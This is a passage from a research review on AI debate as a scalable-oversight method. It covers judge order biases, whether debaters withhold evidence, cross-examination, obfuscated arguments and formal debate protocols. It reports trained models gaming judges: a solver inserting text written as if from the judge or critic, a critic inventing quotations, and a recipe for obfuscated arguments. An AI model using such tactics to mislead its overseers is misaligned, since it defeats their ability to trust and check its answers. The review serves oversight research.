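Researchers can better isolate the effect of order by giving a language model a fixed set of material in one prompt and rearranging it. The debaters don't exchange replies, so any change in the verdict comes from position alone.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same short piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten items. The other nine were neutral and always appeared in the same order. If position had no effect, a model would report the same probability each time. In four of the tested configurations, two of Qwen3 and two of a model called Ibis0, the reported probability shifted more when the evidence came first.

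*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equal amounts of evidence for and against what they already believed. The models generally stayed closer to their original belief when the supporting evidence came first. This is also a primacy effect, but here the evidence conflicts, as it does in a debate.

The same paper found that paraphrases of one document could be nearly as persuasive as separate documents, and sometimes just as persuasive. If a model judging a debate also treats paraphrases as separate evidence, a debater has another reason to disclose early, because they can reword evidence from round one in every later round but can present evidence from the final turn only once. The anchoring debaters in the detective stories used much the same tactic on people.

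In other results, the order of evidence matters but doesn't consistently favor early or late evidence. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model estimated an unknown function from data points that arrived one at a time. Its final estimate depended on their order, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method used for comparison, ended in the same state whatever the order. The language model's confidence also rose and fell as the data came in, even where the Gaussian process's uncertainty fell steadily.

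Bessis and colleagues gave the Polish criminal cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with 720 trials for each model under each set of instructions. Reversing the two blocks of evidence robustly changed GPT-4o's guilt ratings and had a similar but weaker effect on GPT-5.2's. An intermediate rating also affected GPT-4o, but in a different pattern than in people. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove the biases, so telling a model judge to ignore the order of the evidence may not be enough either.

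### Order within a conversation

In a conversation, unlike in a rearranged prompt, the judge's earlier answers become part of what it reads later. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a language model playing a paediatrician consulted other models playing a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist. The order of these conversations affected the paediatrician's confidence in a diagnosis.

In the same study, a model also became less cautious when it had to give a diagnosis and then justify its belief in a specific one. Its answers seemed to be staying consistent with what it had already said. A model judge that has to report a verdict after each round of a debate might likewise defend its early verdicts, which would favour evidence disclosed before the first verdict. No experiment described here tests this in a debate.

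### Which biases reward waiting

The measurements with a clear direction fall on both sides:

| Judge | What varied | What gained |
|---|---|---|
| People weighing conflicting items | Order of the items | Late evidence |
| People rating guilt in criminal cases | Order of two blocks of evidence | Late evidence |
| People judging detective debates | Who spoke first, along with the story | First speaker |
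| Claude 3.5 Haiku judging sequential debates | Who spoke first, along with the extra reply and the choice of side | Second speaker |
| Language models reading one prompt | Position of the same evidence | Early evidence |

People and models differ most clearly outside debates, where people tend to give more weight to late evidence and several models give more weight to early evidence. In debates the pattern appears to be reversed, but both debate results have other possible explanations. In the one direct comparison, Liu and colleagues' six screening models judged the same four unmanipulated debates as people did. People chose the first speaker in 71% of their verdicts, while the models chose the second speaker in 15 of 24, a preference that could easily be chance with so few verdicts.

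These biases matter most for robust evidence. If a reply would not weaken Bob's fact, even a slight recency effect gives him a reason to save it, and a slight primacy effect gives him a reason to show it at once.

Fragile evidence is different because a reply weakens it so much. In the captain's story, the sentence about the unopened report multiplied the odds for Bob's answer by 4 if Alice could not answer it and by 1.5 if she could. Suppose a judge with a primacy bias gives evidence in the final turn only a fraction *w* of its normal weight in log-odds. Bob still does better by waiting if 4^*w* is greater than 1.5, which is true for any *w* above 0.29, so showing the sentence early is better only if the judge would ignore more than 70% of its weight in the final turn.

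## What debaters have done with evidence in experiments

If a judge ignores timing, a debater with fragile evidence does best to save it for a turn that the opponent cannot answer. Most debate experiments were designed to test whether reading a debate helps judges pick the right answer more often, not whether debaters actually hold back evidence in this way. They still offer some evidence about timing: who benefited from moving last, what debaters quoted, and why judges went wrong.

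### The pixel game

In the 2018 pixel game, Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge. They trained it to recognise a handwritten digit from a few randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. Then, without retraining the judge, they had two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both programs chose pixels by simulating thousands of continuations and checking how the judge would decide at the end, so they could plan for the last pixel from the start.

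In one version, the liar had to name its digit before play began and won only if the judge preferred that digit to the true one. In the other, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge's best guess was any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Liar names its digit first | Honest player wins when moving first | Honest player wins when moving last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
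| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The player who moved second, and therefore last, always had an advantage. It was worth 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar could change which digit it argued for, and only about 3 points when it had to commit to one. Irving and colleagues point out that the second player can always ignore the pixel just shown and play as if it had moved first. The advantage probably shrinks when the liar commits to a digit because it can no longer use the last pixel to push the judge towards whichever wrong digit the judge is closest to choosing.

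These figures don't isolate the value of moving last, because the second player could also respond to every earlier move. Neither player could hold back, since each had to reveal a pixel on every turn. The judge saw only the finished set of pixels, so it couldn't favour or distrust the late ones.

Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel per debate, and waiting to reveal it helped the honest side. An honest debater can say that a certain point is the cat's green eye without revealing it. If that is false, the opponent can reveal the pixel to prove it, so an opponent who leaves it hidden in effect accepts the claim. The honest debater waits until the dispute has narrowed to a point that the opponent cannot explain away, then reveals that pixel and wins. Irving and colleagues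 found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew how to play, but they did not test the game formally. The delay does no harm here because the two sides have already argued over what the pixel would show.

### People debating hidden stories

In the 154 debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, the judge chose the right answer 84% of the time. In 96 sessions with a single human consultant, the figure was 74%. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference too small to show which worked better.

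The judge decided when to stop, and human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so a debater who saved a passage for round four would often have lost the chance to use it.

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose wrongly and tagged the causes. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined, but a dishonest one could fill that space with passages that helped its side and leave out the one that would have settled the question. The missing passage never appeared, so this was withholding rather than delay. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the key evidence, but dishonest human consultants still misled the judge 40% of the time.

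Three of the causes tagged in debates bear on timing. The percentages are consistent with 24 misjudged debates, so each covers only a few cases, and one debate could have several tags:

- In 25% of errors (about six debates), the judge stopped after one round, before either debater had answered the other.
- In 8% (about two), the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, leaving no chance to challenge the reason for the change.
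- In 46% (about eleven), the honest debater made poor use of the evidence in the story.

The first two causes show how much harm unanswered material can do. But the judge made those turns final, and the debaters could not be sure in advance that nobody would reply. They might have guessed, since they could see the judge's probabilities.

The third figure is the largest and the easiest to misread as evidence of strategic delay. Michael and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of skill, because the honest debaters who lost had missed a passage or an argument that would have helped them. A debater who delays strategically knows the value of the passage and intends to show it before the debate ends.

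A few of the eleven could still be failed attempts to delay evidence. If the judge stopped early while a debater was saving a passage, the transcript would look the same as if the debater had overlooked it. Successful delay is even harder to find in these figures, because the tags cover only misjudged debates and no tag marks evidence that a winning debater saved for the end.

### Language models that know which round is last

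The debaters in the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues had a better opportunity to save evidence for the end, because they knew that the third round was the last and that neither side could answer the other's speech in it. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single consultant. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76% and 54%.

The most common problem was again missed evidence. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often the story contained a sentence that proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the debater never used it. Debaters also repeated quotations from earlier rounds when they could have added new ones. Michael and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 repeated 35% of its quoted material in debates, compared with 3% for people. If a debater repeats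 old quotations in the last round, it was not saving its best evidence for that round.

Khan and colleagues strengthened their debaters in a way that may also have made them less likely to hold back evidence. The model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge, which improves each speech separately. A first speech without the best quotation would usually seem weaker than one with it, so the second model would tend to reject it, even if saving the quotation would have helped the debater in round three.

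In a separate test, Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates from one round to six, with language models as judges. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. It stayed high in longer debates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, but fell significantly after the second round with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters with the wrong answer become more persuasive to model judges as the debate goes on. But in their own data, the GPT-4-Turbo model that picked the arguments rated the wrong side's speeches as less convincing in each successive round. An extra round also adds text, replies and quotations all at once, so this test cannot isolate the effect of presenting the same quotation later.

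The human judges seem to have made up their minds late. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire during the pilot phase, none said they usually decided after the first round, and seven would have liked more than three rounds.

### Debaters trained on the final verdict

A debater is more likely to learn to hold back evidence if its training rewards an early speech for what happens later in the debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, with this kind of reward. The debates were again about stories hidden from the judge, and each debater gave two speeches, writing each at the same time as its opponent. To score an opening speech, they continued the debate from it in two different ways and averaged the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. An opening speech that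 left out a strong passage would therefore have scored well if the passage convinced the judge when the debater used it in the second speech.

They did not report that this happened. Training did increase the number of words the debaters quoted by 96%, but that figure covers both speeches, so it doesn't show whether the extra quotations came early or late.

The results for a lone consultant are clearer. After training, 98% of the material quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first, although its instructions were to present something new. It disclosed almost all its quotes at the first opportunity, and it had nothing to gain by waiting, because it had no opponent and the judge saw both speeches together at the end.

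The debaters may also have had little reason to wait because replies hardly mattered. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to give a single speech, with no chance to reply, the judge was just as accurate as in two-speech debates. Accuracy was 77% in the two-speech debates and 75% when the judge read arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. A debater gains nothing by avoiding a reply that would not weaken its evidence. The reward may have contributed too, because it was proportional to the judge's final confidence. At least with a Bayesian judge, such a reward gives debaters less reason to wait than a logarithmic score or a reward for winning.

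#### One, two and three turns

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a training study that compared debates of different lengths. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its answers. In one-turn debates, the judge saw only the solution. A critic spoke last in two-turn debates, and the solver spoke last in three-turn debates. The same model played solver and critic, and it was rewarded for every turn based on the judge's final verdict.

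With one turn, the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on. The solver learned to insert text written as if it came from the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. Adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from about 72.6% to 74.7%. In early tests, adding a third turn did not help further.

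The third turn did help when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts then matched the truth best with three turns, less well with two and worst with one, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. With three turns and the weakened judge, the solver was nearly as accurate as with two turns and the normal judge.

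The critic had the last word in the two-turn version, and its behavior there resembles the problem of fragile evidence. It regularly invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The solver could have exposed such claims easily, but it had no turn left to reply, and the weakened judge was easy to sway.

Adding the rebuttal did not stop the critic from bluffing, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the solver got better at solving problems. The solver's rebuttals became aggressive, with bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues call the result tentatively encouraging but say that neither the critic's attacks nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

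This is the best evidence so far that a reply can protect a judge who cannot check claims alone. It is weaker evidence about the effect of delaying disclosure. Besides allowing a reply, a third turn gives the judge more to read and moves the last word from the critic to the solver. Kenton and colleagues describe changes in the tone of the rebuttals, but not whether the solver had left something out of its solution to use later. The solver also had little room to introduce withheld evidence, because the word limit for rebuttals was between 50 and 150, depending on the run.

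### When the judge can see the whole problem

In an experiment that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026, the critic's opening position accounted for nearly all of the debate's effect. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. One model proposed an answer, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. In the full version, the two then exchanged speeches. In a shorter version, the judge saw only their initial positions.

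Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs. In those three, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference, and the judges checked the answers less often when a critic was present. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was the judge, for example, it checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A judge that takes a critic's word like this seems more likely to accept a late claim that nobody has tested.

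Elasky and colleagues did not train their models to debate, and the critic had to choose its position before the first speech. Their result shows that the judge loses little without rebuttals from untrained models. A debater trained to exploit the last round might use it very differently.

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges in October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments in three simultaneous speeches of up to 100 words, with no hidden text to quote from. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate on the question they had been asked. With a single consultant, their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

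Among the model judges, accuracy rose after the debate from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. Every judge answered only before and after the whole debate, so the study cannot show which round changed a judge's answer. The results suggest caution in using model judges as stand-ins for people, since the same kind of debate can help one judge and mislead another.

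### Why saved evidence has not appeared

None of the studies reviewed here varies only the round in which a piece of evidence appears, and none reports that trained debaters save evidence for the end. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that debaters don't wait, because most of the experiments gave them little chance or reason to. Debaters are most likely to delay evidence strategically when the judge doesn't already have it, they know which turn is last, their choices are optimised for the final verdict, and replies change verdicts.

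| Study | Evidence hidden from judge | Fixed number of turns | Debaters optimised for the final verdict | Did replies matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, pixel game | Yes | Yes | Yes, by search | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | No | People, ranked by final score | Not isolated |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, one speech at a time | Unclear |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it |
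| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the weakened judge |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | No source text | Yes | No | Not isolated |

Only the pixel game meets all four conditions, and its rules forced each player to disclose something on every turn.

Holding back evidence also takes skill, because a debater must recognise its best passage to save it for a later round. The models that chose quotations badly in the story debates date from 2023 and 2024. Stronger debaters might make fewer of these mistakes and also be better at timing their disclosures.

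### The missing experiment

Researchers could start with existing transcripts by recording the round in which each verified quotation first appears. For the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, they could also record how far the judge's probability then moved. But the debaters chose when to quote, so late quotations may differ from early ones in other ways. To measure the effect of timing itself, an experimenter has to choose the round at random.

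The captain's story can serve as an example. Judges would read one of four prepared transcripts containing the same facts about the captain:

1. Bob quotes the sentence about the unopened report in round one, and Alice answers with the breakfast scene.
2. Bob quotes it in round one, and Alice never answers it.
3. Bob quotes it in his last speech, and Alice gets an extra turn to answer it.
4. Bob quotes it in his last speech, and Alice gets no chance to answer it.

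The breakfast scene has to appear in each transcript so that all four versions contain the same facts. In versions 2 and 4, Alice could quote it early as background, without connecting it to the report. She would also need a speech on some neutral point, as long as her reply, so that all four versions are the same length. The remaining speeches should be identical and not mention the sentence.

Comparing versions 2 and 4 shows the effect of position when there is no reply. Comparing 1 with 2, or 3 with 4, shows the effect of the reply at each position. A real debater usually chooses between 1 and 4, which differ in both position and reply, so an experiment that compared only those two would not show whether the late position or the missing reply had swayed the judge.

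In version 2, Alice had several turns to answer and did not, so a careful judge may conclude that she had no answer. Her silence in version 4 is not evidence of this. To separate this inference from the effect of position, the experimenter could tell some judges that the rules prevented Alice from answering that sentence in either version.

A similar instruction would test whether judges are suspicious of late evidence. It would tell some judges that Bob had read the whole story before the debate, and others that he was still searching it during the debate. If the first group gave the late sentence less credit, they would be treating the delay as a reason for doubt, which can deter a debater from waiting.

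The design should include many stories, with robust and fragile items supporting both right and wrong answers. A separate group of judges can measure beforehand how much persuasive force each item loses when someone answers it. Every story should appear in all four versions, each read by different judges, so that differences in difficulty between stories are not mistaken for effects of timing. Most judges should give a probability only at the end, because giving a provisional verdict can affect the final one.

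An experimenter needs about 350 independent verdicts per version, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Reusing the same stories and judges would raise that number. The total is large but manageable, since Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments in their main test and 6,476 over the whole project.

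This experiment would show whether waiting helps a debater win, but not whether debaters learn to wait. To test that, researchers would have to train debaters on the final verdict and give each one a marked passage at the start, so that a debater who disclosed it late could not simply have found it late. In half of the training runs, the opponent would get a turn after the debater's last speech. The researchers would record when each debater first quoted its passage.

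If debaters learned to delay fragile passages but not robust ones, and only when no reply could follow, they would be avoiding scrutiny. If they delayed both kinds whether or not a reply could follow, a more likely explanation would be that the judge favoured late evidence. The researchers would also need to compare passages of equal length, since a debater with limited space has to leave something for later even when it isn't trying to hide it.

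## Vague claims, and protocols that fix them early

A debater can show all its evidence in round one and still keep something back by leaving its claims vague. In the captain's story, Bob might write that the captain "had no real knowledge of the problem". If Alice quotes the breakfast scene, he can reply that a remark about a noise isn't knowledge. If she found a passage where a sailor mentions a crack, he could say he meant knowledge from an official report. Because he picks the meaning only after seeing her attack, the vague claim gives him much the same advantage as saving evidence for later.

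### Evasion and ambiguity in debates about physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on short but tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that the early debates, in free text, did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

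Some dishonest debaters avoided answering questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied within the iceberg. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. This used up a turn without putting an answer on record, and judges found it hard to track which questions were still open.

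The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater stated a few short claims, the opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims. The judge decided the whole debate on its last round, which was meant to concern something very narrow. This made it harder to change the subject, but debaters had more to gain from ambiguity because they had to state their claims in 250 characters, without much of the surrounding context.

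Suppose an iceberg with air inside it floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow, because the escaped air no longer takes up room below the waterline. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not increase. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, so the debater uses the first when the opponent attacks the claim about displacement and the second when the opponent attacks the claim about overflow.

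The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but the explanation takes up space and is hard for a judge to follow. The judge also can't punish every unclear phrase, because honest debaters write ambiguous sentences too when they have only 250 characters.

### Questioning a saved copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which works as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
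2. Later, the opponent chooses a statement and puts a question of up to 200 characters to the copy that made it.
3. The copy answers without knowing how the debate went afterwards, so it can't tell which part of its argument the opponent intends to attack.
4. The opponent may ask the question perhaps ten times. The copies that answer cannot communicate with each other.
5. The opponent quotes whichever answers help its case. The judge reads only those.

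*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes this procedure as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and then asking the opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copies usually answer that it means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually say it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the answers conflict, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. If a copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the refusal.

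A debater's copies cannot tell which meaning of a claim will be convenient later, and they have no way to agree on one, so the debater does best to settle what it means before making the claim. Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination in effect makes debaters construct their whole argument at the start.

It could also make delayed evidence riskier. Alice might ask Bob's copy from round one whether any passage shows that the captain had not opened the report. If the copy says yes, she can reply to that passage before Bob uses it. If it says no, she can quote the answer, and Bob will contradict himself if he produces the passage in his final turn. Alice can ask this because she has read the story too. If Bob alone had seen the evidence, she could ask only a general question, such as whether he had anything else to show, and an evasive answer would be much harder to catch.

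Cross-examination can hurt an honest debater, because it may answer an obscure question in two different ways, and an opponent with ten answers to choose from will quote the most damaging ones. Barnes and colleagues also worry that training could be unstable. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, yet the opponent is a copy of the same model.

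#### What people cannot do

A protocol can easily run a second copy of a language model with the later messages removed from its input, whereas a person can't be copied or made to forget the last three rounds.

Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes that human debaters could use. In one, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the disputed statement, the debater confirms the answer, and both sides replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back.

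The other substitute gives each debater a partner who stays outside the debate. When Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer to fit what came later in the debate, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers and the whole debate so far, and Alice wins if her partner can tell which answer came from Bob's partner. The team had not tested this version.

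#### The gain in theory

Complexity theory gives a measure of how much cross-examination adds. Irving and colleagues had shown that ordinary debate, with ideal debaters of unlimited computing power, lets a limited judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, though the proof may be exponentially long.

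For example, a debater might claim that a computation with astronomically many steps ends in a certain state, when each state along the way is too long to write down. In an ordinary debate, the debater can describe these states only loosely and can change the details as the dispute narrows. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies of the debater from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state. The opponent can quote any contradiction between their answers. If the answers are consistent, the debater is as committed as if it had written out every state in advance. The opponent can then narrow the dispute to a wrong step, where the judge needs to compare only a few digits.

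### When nobody can find the flaw

This result assumes that the honest debater can always find the wrong step. In late 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that real debaters often couldn't. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error, and neither side would know where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

RSA-2048, a published number 617 digits long, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can choose some value *X* and argue that the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements is false. To say which, the honest debater would need to know something about the factors, and finding them is far harder than running the test. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help,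 because almost every range the judge checks contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular case would defeat a debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing. They had more trouble with the physics questions. For every question they had been studying, they could apparently construct an obfuscated argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one. Their recipe is roughly this:

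1. Pick a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Defend the sub-claim in the same way, and keep going.

After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater does not need to know which sub-claims are false.

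Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too, and one false step could also ruin them. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each reached about 30 sub-questions with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single sub-question to favour the honest side.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and the judge can check only ten steps at random, the judge finds the error 1% of the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as a forced draw. In earlier protocols, a debater who could not identify a flaw in the opponent's argument lost, so a dishonest debater could avoid losing by obfuscating.

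Early disclosure does not guarantee a useful debate. A debater making an obfuscated argument can disclose every step in round one and leave the opponent plenty of turns to reply, but the opponent will have no useful reply to make.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could rely only on arguments that were small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would require many flaws. Later researchers turned both ideas into formal protocols. In all of them, Alice makes a claim and Bob challenges it, whereas in the captain's story each defends an answer.

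### Writing out the whole argument first

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols that keep the argument small enough to search for errors. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her complete reasoning at the start. Bob then names one step that he considers wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier parts it depends on, and decides whether it is correct. Alice wins if it is, and Bob wins otherwise.

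Bob speaks last, but he can only point to something Alice has already written, and the judge checks it. He therefore gains nothing by saving a surprise for his last turn. The error-free debate that Glazer and Rubinstein describe limits the final speaker in much the same way.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

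In another version, Alice predicts how people will judge, since they don't always agree. In one example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that the flaw is there. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters judge whether the flaw is there, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

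The number of raters depends on *K*, which measures how far small errors in individual judgments can shift the final result. When *K* is 1, the figures in the proof require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows how the work required grows with longer arguments, but does not give a practical number of raters.

Obfuscation fails here because Bob can redo every step. But Alice has to write everything down, including steps that nobody would have disputed. A programmer defending a piece of code, for example, would have to answer every plausible criticism in advance in the documentation. The protocol also applies only if there is a complete argument that people could judge step by step and that is short enough to write out.

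### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

A later protocol lets Alice expand only the disputed part of her argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in a later version.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
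2. Alice states whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true.
4. Alice picks the sub-claim for the next round, ideally the one on which Bob is furthest from the truth.
5. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

In each round before the last, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with the one his new estimates imply. Alice is rewarded if the two differ in the direction she predicted and penalized by the same rule if she was wrong. These rewards and penalties grow each round. If Bob gives misleading estimates early and honest ones later, he loses more from the inconsistency than he had gained, so he has no reason to delay giving honest estimates.

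Suppose Alice lists ten sub-claims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. In earlier protocols, Bob had to find the false one. Here he can give each sub-claim a 10% chance of being false, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither can find the flaw, Alice loses, because she made the argument.

The protocol can also reject some correct arguments. It requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If every way of breaking down a true claim is unstable, Alice loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as erring on the side of safety.

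The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is weaker than in the doubly-efficient protocol. It holds on average over many questions, and it ensures only that for each strategy Alice might use, Bob has some strategy that does well against it. Bob's best strategy may change whenever Alice's does, so the paper recommends training Bob for several updates each time Alice gets one. The computation the proof allows Bob also rises more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round, so Alice can list only a few.

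*When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes the first end-to-end test of this protocol. They trained language models on tasks that require reasoning over long texts, and reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Rejecting arguments that depend on too little

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems, with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. Each round then has the following steps:

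1. Alice lists all her sub-claims and states whether each one is true or false. She loses at once if her own answers do not support her claim under the agreed rule.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If it exceeds a limit set beforehand, he objects and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

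After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

In the paper's main example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone accepts that it is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice reviews the papers and reports that two thirds of them do. If her overall claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she counted. His chance of picking a misreported one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

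Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice counts only 50 as supportive. One misreported paper would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, he can instead object that her claim depends on too narrow a margin.

The measure of sensitivity is a number *ρ*, called fractional block sensitivity. To find it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest sum that meets this condition, and that sum is *ρ*. If he then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false answer whenever the claim is false.

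If Alice counts 66 of 99 papers as supportive, the majority is false only if she misreported at least 17 of them. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. The table gives the figures for other counts.

| Papers Alice counts as supportive, of 99 | Fewest misreported if her claim is false | Bob's chance of picking one | *ρ* | *ρ*³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
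| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 8 |

#### The cost of more rounds

The last column covers three rounds. Suppose Alice's claim about each paper depends on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those depends on a majority of 99 more. Bob has to pick a false answer three times in a row. His chance is at least 1/*ρ* each time, so it is at least 1/*ρ*³ over three rounds, or 1/*ρ*^*d* over *d* rounds.

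The protocol makes up for this by repeating the debate. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. With 66 of 99 at every level, about 175 debates give a 95% chance of catching a false claim, and each debate needs only one human check. The full argument has 99³, or 970,299, claims at its lowest level. The doubly-efficient protocol could settle it with one human check in total, but the debaters would have to work through the whole argument.

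Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. A protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking for one judgment at a time needs a number of judgments that grows at least in proportion to *ρ*^*d*. This holds even if the judge sees the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob.

#### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

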